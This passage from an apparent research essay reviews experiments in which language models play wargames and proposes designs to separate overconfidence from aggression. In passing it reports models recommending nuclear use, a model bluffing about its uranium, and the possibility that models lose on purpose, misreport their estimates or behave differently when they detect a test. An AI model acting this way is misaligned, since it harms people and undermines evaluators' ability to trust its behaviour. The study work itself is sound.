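GPT-5 gave a pre-emptive argument for one first-round attack, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". When the players knew that the game would last ten rounds, many used backward induction instead. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players should attack. Because both can foresee this, they have no reason to keep the peace in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Three-quarters of the wars in this version of the game began in the first round.

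Chupilkin classed 27.9% of the models' explanations in the baseline games as precautionary or pre-emptive by looking for recurring phrases. But this figure is weak evidence about the attackers, because most of the explanations came from peaceful games. A peaceful game produced 20 explanations, while a war in the first round produced only two. The baseline games should therefore have produced about 666 explanations, of which only 106 came from games that ended in war. About 186 were classed as precautionary or pre-emptive, so at least 80 of these must have come from peaceful games.

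The required answer format also listed the action before the reasoning, so a model's written explanation may justify a choice it had already made. Payne's procedure is better in this respect because the models had to commit to a forecast before choosing an action.

#### Peace before anyone had read a message

Allowing messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34. Wars in which both sides attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose slightly from 25 to 27. Chupilkin concludes that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes.

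Nearly all the wars began in the first round, but players could see each other's messages only from the second round on, so reassuring messages cannot explain why first-round wars fell from 51 to 33. Perhaps the models expected an opponent who could talk to be less dangerous, or perhaps having to write a public message made them choose an action that would sound reasonable beside it. Later messages may have helped to keep the peace, but there were few later wars to prevent, since only one baseline game that was peaceful in the first round ended in war.

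### When refusing peace is the right choice

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), fifteen models played 54 matches of a strategy game in which each side builds mines, tanks and nuclear weapons on a map it can only partly see. A player wins by destroying the enemy base or getting the opponent to surrender, and the players can also agree to a draw. The models made 14 peace offers and accepted one.

The scoring makes this weaker evidence of overconfidence or aggression than it first appears. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing. If a player's chance of winning is p and the match can end in a draw only through peace, playing on is worth 3p points on average, which is more than the 1 point for peace whenever p is above one-third.

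Suppose two players each put their chance of winning at 0.4. Each expects 1.2 points from playing on, so both should refuse peace. Their estimates add up to only 0.8, which is the opposite of mutual optimism. Both estimates may also be right, because both sides lost if they launched nuclear weapons in the same turn. If the chance of this is one in five, two evenly matched players each have a 0.4 chance of winning.

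Peace paid the players 2 points in total and a win paid 3, so playing on added a point, unlike war in the bargaining model. Both players would prefer peace only if each put its chance of winning below one-third. If exactly one side is going to win and both know the odds, at least one of them has a chance of a half or more and should refuse peace.

Refusals of peace would have been more informative if peace had been worth 2 points to each side. Players who cared only about points would then have refused it only if they put their chance of winning above two-thirds. If two such players had both refused, their estimates would have added up to more than 1.33.

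The instructions may also have discouraged peace. They presented nuclear and military victory as the ways to win, mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw, and told players to push tanks into enemy territory. Ricci acknowledges that the wording probably steered the models toward winning outright.

#### The one offer that worked

The accepted offer came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had a working missile silo and 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed for a launch. Its opponent, GLM 5.2, had 11 units. DeepSeek claimed to have 25 and told GLM to accept a draw or face defeat. GLM judged the threat credible and accepted. Ricci describes this as the only case in which a model deterred its opponent by communicating.

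GLM's decision made sense, because one guaranteed point was better than a small chance of three. It is harder to explain why DeepSeek made an offer that gave up two points when it was probably about to win. Perhaps it underrated its position or feared that GLM was also close to launching, which would mean that misjudging the odds can also lead to peace.

#### Ultimatums and empty threats

Players could also demand surrender, and the threatened side got half a point for accepting. By the same arithmetic, it should have refused only if its chance of winning was above one-sixth. Models accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums. These refusals suggest optimism more strongly than the rejected peace offers do, because the threshold is so low.

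But players could not see how much uranium their opponent had, and they had good reason to distrust threats. In matches that ended in nuclear or military victory, 28% of the loser's messages in the last four turns contained a threat or boast, compared with 27% of the winner's. Players could therefore infer almost nothing about who was ahead from an opponent's confident tone. A model that ignored an ultimatum may have done so because such messages were usually uninformative, rather than because it overrated its own position.

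### Different choices at the same odds

An experiment can rule out optimism as a cause of fighting by making victory certain. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two imaginary countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The experimenter writes the first nine rounds of the crisis, and the model advises the nuclear power in the tenth and final round. A nuclear launch destroys the other country, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game.

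Jensen and colleagues report that, in an experiment that varied only the language of the prompt, some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Launching led to victory in both versions, so overestimating its chance of success cannot explain the difference. Models might still have disagreed about whether their side could win without launching. Comparisons between simulations therefore need care, because a change that leaves the strategic facts the same can greatly affect whether a model attacks.

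A model can give different answers even to the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying details such as which country the model was advising. They ran each prompt five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. The share of responses in these scenarios that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

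Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype, but a weaker country may also have fewer good alternatives. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge from their design whether such differences are appropriate. They measured recommendations but did not ask how likely each option was to succeed. The inconsistency they found is also a problem for small tournaments like Payne's, where one unusual choice can decide a game.

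#### Telling a model the odds, or asking for them

A language model that knows its chance of winning a war may still misjudge whether a threat will make its opponent back down. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found a similar mistake outside a crisis. Researchers told a model its exact chance of getting a task right, and the model chose how much confidence to report to a user, who would decide whether to give it the task. The models often misreported their confidence, partly because they misjudged the user. In situations where a high report would always win them the task, they put the chance of that at 68% on average.

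Asking models for their beliefs outside a game can also be misleading. In the chess variant with a hidden royal piece, Joshi found that tests on isolated positions overstated models' performance in real games, by 28 percentage points for one model and 41 for another. Researchers who want a model's estimate of its chance of winning should therefore ask during the crisis. To keep the question from influencing the next move, they could question a copy of the model, as MafiaScope does. Joshi describes this tool, which questions copies of players in a party game about hidden roles and keeps their answers out of the game.

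### Prompts that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make models less aggressive. They reused the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ran it ten times for each change. Each country received a score for its actions, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

The researchers changed the prompt in three ways. In one version, they added a 50-word summary of research on escalation. In another, they asked the model to write privately about how to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others. In the third, they asked it to write about de-escalation strategies. Separately, they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

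| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Write about balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

None of these changes required altering the model's view of its chances. Asking for de-escalation strategies comes close to telling a model to de-escalate, so it may simply have followed the instruction. Lowering the temperature gives a model no new information or goal, yet it nearly halved the score, which suggests that much of the original escalation came from actions the model would usually not have chosen. An observer who saw only the attacks could easily have mistaken this randomness for aggression.

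Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They regard their small model as a hard test because it had little safety training. But they tested only one model, and only in a scenario that began without a crisis. Their scores also do not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. GPT-5.2 lost four times when there was no deadline, which shows that restraint can lead to defeat when a rival takes advantage of it.

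Asking stronger models to reflect may also not be enough to prevent escalation. Payne's models had to assess the situation and the risk of miscalculation before every choice, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In one game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then in the same turn threatened to destroy its opponent's cities.

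## How to tell overconfidence from aggression

Overconfidence and aggression can lead two sides to turn down exactly the same offers. Once the bargaining model includes each side's taste for fighting, gA and gB, the least that A will accept is pA − cA + gA and the least that B will accept is pB − cB + gB. No deal exists when the two minimums add up to more than the whole prize, that is, when

pA + pB + gA + gB > 1 + cA + cB.

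All three pairs below meet this condition. In each, the true odds are even and war costs each side 0.1.

| Pair | Each side's win estimate | Each side's taste for fighting | Least each accepts | Least each accepts once told the odds | Deal possible once told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.65 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | yes |
| Aggressive | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | no |
| Some of both | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | yes |

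All three pairs refuse an even split and fight before they learn the odds, but only the aggressive pair still does so afterwards. The last pair, which is both overconfident and inclined to fight, would settle if it lost either trait, so there is no single way to say how much each trait contributed to its war.

A taste for fighting worth 0.15 also has the same effect as a cost that is 0.15 lower, so a player who enjoys war is hard to tell from one who doesn't care about imaginary soldiers. Experimenters can reduce this problem by deducting the costs of war from players' earnings.

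### What choices alone cannot show

Economists have long had the same difficulty with ordinary decisions. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters have concluded from this that people value fairness.

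Manski considers six kinds of proposer, who differ in whether they care about fairness and in how likely they think the other player is to accept each offer. With $100 to divide, four of the six offer $50. Two of the four are selfish and offer half only because they expect the other player to reject anything much lower. Another selfish proposer, who thinks even tiny offers have about a 50 percent chance of acceptance, offers $25.

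Economists have usually solved this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct and attributing everything else to their preferences. A researcher who did that here would mistake overconfidence for aggression, concluding that each side of the overconfident pair had a taste for fighting worth 0.15. Manski also finds the assumption implausible, because people trying to predict their own futures face the same shortage of data as the economists who study them. He recommends asking people for their expectations as numerical probabilities and combining the answers with their choices.

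Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe behavior as the product of a reward function, which is what an agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all the agent's mistakes. Overconfidence is part of the planner, while a taste for fighting is part of the reward function. The paper shows that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that behavior whatever the agent wants. This holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation does not help.

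Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. A leader who loves war and chooses well acts the same as one who hates war and always picks the worst option by his own standards, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the leader wants nothing and just acts this way.

This limit applies to experiments too. A player who settles after learning the odds may have been overconfident, or may have had a love of fighting that disappeared on learning them. The data fit both explanations, and we dismiss the second because we assume that learning the odds doesn't change a person's tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

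Separating overconfidence from aggression requires three fairly modest assumptions. Information about the odds should change agents' beliefs but not their preferences, agents should usually choose what they expect to be better for them, and the estimates they state should be close to the ones they act on. Yamin and colleagues rely on something like the first assumption in their study of medical decisions. They allow a model's preferences to depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on how the case is described, because otherwise any decision could be explained by some preference. They can partly test whether stated estimates guide decisions, but they note that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its estimates.

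### Asking for a win estimate before the choice

The most direct test is to ask players how likely they are to win before they decide whether to fight. If A refuses a share x, its taste for fighting, gA, must be larger than x − pA + cA, where pA is the chance of winning it reported and cA is its cost of war. Suppose A refuses half the prize when its cost of war is 0.1. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.65, war is worth 0.55 to it even without a taste for fighting, which is enough to explain the refusal. If A puts its chance at 0.5, war is worth only 0.4, so A must value the fight itself at more than 0.1.

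Players need a reason to answer honestly. A scoring rule that rewards honesty is called proper, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a common example, the quadratic score, which is the squared-error penalty that Friedman used for the security officials. A player who believes she has a 70 percent chance of winning would expect a penalty of 0.21 if she said 70 percent, 0.25 if she said 50 percent and 0.30 if she claimed certainty. Paying players in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual result would instead reward exaggeration. The same player would expect to earn 0.58 of the maximum by saying 70 percent, but 0.70 by claiming certainty.

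#### When paying for honesty changes the fight

Rewarding accurate estimates can distort the decision the experimenter wants to explain. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, give the example of a student who earns money for correct answers on a multiple-choice test and also for predicting whether each answer is correct. If she doesn't know the right answer, she may do best to choose an obviously wrong one and predict that it is wrong. A wargame player rewarded for accurate predictions could similarly predict defeat and then lose on purpose.

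Pęski and Stewart prove that an experimenter can reward honest answers without giving players a reason to change their choice by asking what payoff they expect from it. If the prize is $10 and war costs $1, a player who expects to make $5.50 by fighting puts their chance of winning at 65%. By contrast, there is often no way to reward people for honestly stating the probability that their choice was the best one without giving them a reason to choose differently.

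A simpler solution is also possible in a wargame. A computer can pick the winner by a random draw that players cannot influence, and do so for every pair, including those that settle. The experimenter can then score every estimate whether or not there is a war, so players have no reason to fight or avoid fighting to improve their scores. Players who choose peace also give estimates, which the experimenter needs to test the cost hypothesis.

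#### Betting against yourself

A cautious player who intends to fight might understate her chances of winning, so that she earns a good score for her prediction if she loses the war. This hedging could make an overconfident attacker look like an accurate one who likes fighting. Pęski and Stewart cite evidence that people hedge in some experiments.

The standard remedy is to pay for either the prediction or the game, chosen at random afterwards, so that players can't use one to hedge against the other. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) recommends this, and *M Equilibrium* (2018) used it in experiments where people played simple games and predicted their opponents' moves. However, random payment does not stop a player from predicting defeat and then losing on purpose, because she still gains from losing the war whenever the prediction is chosen for payment.

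#### Estimates that fit the decision

People may also report high confidence to justify a decision they have already made. Asking for their estimate before they choose prevents this only if they have not already decided privately, and it may lead them to choose an action that matches the estimate. Payne required models to explain any mismatch between their forecasts and their actions, which may have encouraged them to avoid mismatches.

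An experimenter can put the two questions to separate copies of a language model, so that neither copy sees the other's answer. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case without stating a probability, copied the conversation at that point, and asked the copies different questions. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

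But the reasoning that precedes both the estimate and the action may already have settled what the model will do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving around simple grid worlds. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision and made the model act immediately, its action followed the inserted reasoning. So a copy of the model without the earlier reasoning should also give an estimate. If that estimate is 0.5 and the one after the reasoning is 0.65, the reasoning may have produced both the added confidence and the attack.

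It is also unclear what would reward a model for honesty. Yamin and colleagues told four models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. For three of them, this changed the answers about as little as repeating the question did, while Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more. A scoring rule in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and the estimates need other checks.

Players should give a second estimate after learning that their opponent has refused to settle, because a mistake like Alice's in the dice game appears only then.

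### Telling players the odds

In the stated-odds treatment, players learn their true chance of winning before they decide. Many of those who fought because they misjudged the odds should now settle, while those who like fighting should continue to fight, as the aggressive pair does in the table above. This test does not depend on players reporting their beliefs honestly.

Telling players the odds can fail if they don't believe them, or if they drift back toward optimism as the debating models did. If a pair keeps fighting, the experimenter should ask both players for new estimates before concluding that they like to fight. The experimenter should also announce the odds to both players publicly, because a player who learns them privately may still worry that the other is deluded.

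Hearing "50 percent" might also suggest an equal split to players. To check for this, the experimenter can make some contests unequal and announce the true odds. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A should refuse an even split, and both sides should prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to fighting. Players who still agree to an even split are responding to something other than the odds.

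The announcement removes uncertainty as well as overconfidence, so even a clear success could be due to either. It would also prevent the wars that Slantchev and Tarar describe, in which a side with accurate beliefs gambles on a low offer. Estimates made before the announcement can help distinguish the two explanations, because only an overconfident group's estimates will be too high on average. The experimenter can also have a computer propose the division, so that neither side can gamble on a low offer.

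### Judging the fight from another seat

An experimenter can show the same evidence to two opposing players and an outsider, then ask all three for each side's odds of winning. If each player rates their own side's chances higher than the outsider does, taking a side has probably distorted their judgment. If all three agree on the odds and the players fight anyway, taking a side has not distorted their estimates.

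The outsider should be asked both whether A will win and whether B will win, because people and models tend to overrate whichever statement they are asked about. Suppose the leaders of A and B each put their own chances at 0.65, while outsiders give an average of 0.55 to each question. The two sides' chances must add up to 1, so the leaders are overconfident by 0.15 on average. The form of the question accounts for 0.05 of that, and having a side accounts for the other 0.10.

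This comparison will miss errors that everyone shares. A dossier that makes attacking look easy could lead the outsider to overrate the attacker's chances as much as the attacker does. Agreement between the three seats therefore does not show that nobody is overconfident. To detect a shared error, the experimenter needs to know the true odds.

In an experiment with people, each seat needs a different, randomly assigned person, because nobody can forget which side they were on. Copies of one language model can fill all three seats with no memory of the other seats. Each copy can also recommend whether A should fight. If the outsider gives A the same chance of winning as A's leader does but recommends peace, the disagreement comes from something other than the odds, such as the leader's taste for fighting or a belief that leaders should be tough.

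### Changing the costs and the stakes

Raising the cost of war until a player stops fighting measures how much the player values war over peace. Suppose peace gives a player $4 of a $10 prize and the true odds of winning a war are even. A player who judges those odds correctly and has no taste for fighting should fight only if war costs less than $1. If another player keeps fighting until the cost reaches $2.50, that player values war at $1.50 more, but the cutoff alone doesn't show whether the difference comes from overconfidence or a taste for fighting.

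Repeating the measurement with a larger prize can help distinguish overconfidence from aggression. A player who overestimates her chance of winning by 0.15 overvalues a war for $10 by $1.50 and a war for $20 by $3. A player who enjoys fighting for its own sake may enjoy it just as much whatever the prize.

| Player | Fights for $10 if war costs less than | Fights for $20 if war costs less than | Fights for $10, odds stated, if war costs less than |
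|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no taste for fighting | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Overconfident (win estimate 0.65) | $2.50 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Taste for fighting worth $1.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 | $2.50 |

Comparing prizes requires neither honest estimates nor announced odds. But it assumes that the pleasure of fighting does not grow with the prize, which is doubtful if bigger wars are more exciting. It works best alongside the stated-odds treatment, which does not need that assumption.

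#### Attitudes to risk

A player who likes risk may fight even if her beliefs are accurate and she has no taste for fighting. Caution can hide overconfidence, because a cautious player may settle even when she overestimates her chances of winning. If language models are as risk-averse in wargames as Barkan and colleagues found them to be with programming contracts, overconfident models will fight less often than the simple bargaining model predicts.

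The experimenter can separate a liking for risk from a taste for fighting by offering the same gamble without an opponent. The player either keeps the certain payoff or enters a random draw with the same odds, prize and cost as the war. Someone who refuses the draw but chooses the war must be attracted by something other than the odds and payoffs, while someone who chooses both may just like to gamble. The experimenter should word the draw and the war as similarly as possible, since some weaker models are more reluctant to act when a choice is called a bet.

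### Harm with nothing to win

A player might also be allowed to pay $1 after the final round to destroy $3 of the other player's money. A taste for harming the opponent can explain why someone would pay, but overconfidence cannot, because there is nothing to win and no result to predict.

A wish to finish ahead can also lead a player to pay to destroy an opponent's money. Paying $1 to destroy $3 leaves the player $2 better off relative to the opponent. If it costs $3 to destroy $1, someone who cares only about finishing ahead will stop. A few players may do harm just because the experiment offers them nothing else to do, so they should also have a harmless way to spend the same money. Others may want revenge, which the experimenter can check for by offering some players the choice before their opponents have done anything.

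A player who refuses to pay to do harm may still like fighting. Some people enjoy fighting an armed opponent but would not enjoy robbing a helpless one. A language model might refuse because destroying someone's money for no reason looks plainly wrong, then attack in a wargame because attacking is a normal part of such games. Refusing to pay is therefore weaker evidence against aggression than paying is for it.

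### Fear of being attacked first

A player who is realistic about the odds and dislikes war may still attack if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side has half the prize in peace, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The odds are normally even, but a side that attacks while the other waits has a 0.58 chance of winning.

| Player's choice | Surprise helps: opponent waits | Surprise helps: opponent attacks | Surprise makes no difference: opponent waits | Surprise makes no difference: opponent attacks |
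|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attack | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When surprise gives the attacker an advantage, attacking is the better choice for any player who thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one in five. When surprise makes no difference, waiting is never worse, however frightened the player is. Removing the advantage of surprise should therefore stop attacks caused by fear, but not those caused by overconfidence or a taste for fighting.

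An experimenter could remove this advantage by requiring a turn's notice before any attack. In Chupilkin's game, a GPT-5 player proposed such a rule, offering to announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before attacking. Nothing held the players to their promises, but an experimenter could enforce the rule. Players should then estimate their chances with and without surprise, because some may still believe that surprise helps.

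Removing the advantage of surprise also makes attacking less attractive to a player who isn't afraid but expects an easy victory. To isolate fear, the experimenter can let only one side attack and keep that side's advantage. If that side still attacks, it is not acting out of fear, because its opponent cannot attack first.

### Playing a part and recognizing a test

A person or model playing a bold leader, like the premier in Payne's simulation, may express confidence and attack because the role seems to call for both. The instructions could raise the player's estimate of the odds of winning, give the player a reason to act aggressively whatever the estimate, or both. The experimenter should run the same crisis with a bold leader, a cautious leader and a leader with no assigned personality. If telling the player the odds makes a bold leader settle, the role probably worked by inflating the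 player's confidence. If the bold leader keeps fighting, the player may be doing so because the role calls for it.

It is unclear whether a model counts as aggressive if it attacks only when told to play a bold character. It isn't aggressive by default, but it would be dangerous if anyone gave it that instruction. Researchers should report its behavior with and without the assigned personality instead of averaging the two.

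A model may also detect that it is being tested, and then behave peacefully to make a good impression or attack freely because nobody will get hurt. If this happened equally often in every condition, it would change the overall number of wars but not the differences between conditions. But some treatments look more like tests than others. Real leaders never learn their exact chance of winning, so stating the odds could help a model detect the test, and it might settle for that reason.

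As a precaution, researchers can include an equally precise but irrelevant number in the other conditions, such as the chance of rain on the border. They can then ask separate copies of the model whether the crisis is real and what the researchers want to find out. The answers can't prove that the copies playing the wargame were unsuspecting, but if suspicion is much more common in one condition than another, the comparison between them is unreliable.

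### An experiment for language-model agents

These tests are most useful together, and a fairly small experiment could include most of them. Two agents have to divide 100 points. If they fight, each loses 10 points and the winner takes all 100, so their combined total is 80 after a war and 100 after a peaceful split. This avoids the scoring problem in *Age of LLM*. The experimenter should tell each agent to finish with as many points as possible, and explain that finishing ahead of the other earns nothing extra.

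Both agents read the same description of the two armies, so neither has private information. A computer program with fixed rules determines the war's outcome, and the experimenter runs it thousands of times beforehand to find the true odds. Joshi similarly used an opponent with published rules so that he could work out how well anyone could have predicted its behavior. The main comparison uses evenly matched armies, described in many different ways. The experimenter also uses unequal armies to check that agents respond to the odds.

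After the agents have reasoned about the crisis, separate copies of them estimate their chances of winning. Each playing agent then says, for every share from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, whether it would accept that share or attack. The computer picks a division at random and applies both agents' answers to it. War follows unless both accept. Because their answers do not affect which division comes up, the agents gain nothing by exaggerating their demands. Each agent's answers show the smallest share it would accept, and no deal exists if the two minimums add up to more than 100.

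The experimenter varies two things and runs all four combinations. The odds are either stated or withheld, and surprise either raises a lone attacker's chance of winning to 58 percent or makes no difference. In two separate decisions, each agent also chooses whether to trade 50 certain points for the same gamble, run as a random draw with stated odds, and whether to give up some of its own points to destroy another agent's. The table shows the results to expect from each cause if it is strong enough to prevent a deal by itself.

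| Cause | Odds withheld, surprise useless | Odds stated, surprise useless | Odds withheld, surprise helps | Odds stated, surprise helps | Enters the random draw | Pays to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | deal | deal | deal | deal | no | no |
| Overconfidence | no deal | deal | no deal | deal | no | no |
| Taste for fighting | no deal | no deal | no deal | no deal | no | perhaps |
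| Fear of attack | deal | deal | no deal | no deal | no | no |
| Liking for risk | no deal | no deal | no deal | no deal | yes | no |

Some agents may fit none of these rows because they choose almost at random. Okcu and colleagues found that models often had better information about their situation than they acted on, so a model might represent the odds correctly and still attack. The list of shares helps to reveal random choices, because an agent with a taste for fighting should refuse every share below some level and accept every share above it. An agent that accepts 45, refuses 50 and accepts 55 is inconsistent, and repeating the question will show how often this happens.

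The unit of analysis should be the pair of agents, because whether a deal exists depends on both, so a hundred games provide a hundred observations, not two hundred. Fifty games that use the same description of the armies provide much less evidence than fifty games with different descriptions, since a single misleading phrase could affect every game. If different pairs take part in each condition, the experimenter needs about 100 pairs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent in the share of games that end in war. With 20 games per condition, the number Chupilkin ran for each model, that chance is about one in four.

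Fresh copies of an agent can also face the same crisis in every condition without remembering the others. Suppose surprise gives no advantage, and 60 of 100 pairs have no possible deal when the odds are withheld, but only 25 when they are stated. Misjudged odds were probably necessary for the failure in at least 35 pairs, although in some of them a slight taste for fighting may also have been needed, as in the last pair in the first table. If the agents in 10 of the remaining 25 pairs also enter the random draw, a liking for risk could explain those 10 failures. The other 15 pairs would be the best candidates for aggression, provided that their agents choose consistently and believe the odds.

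Some agents probably won't believe the stated odds. The main comparison should include every pair, including those in which an agent still puts its chances at 60 percent after reading that they are even. Those agents may be the most stubbornly overconfident, and removing them only from the stated-odds condition would make the treatment look more effective than it was. The agents' estimates can be used afterwards to explain why some pairs kept fighting.
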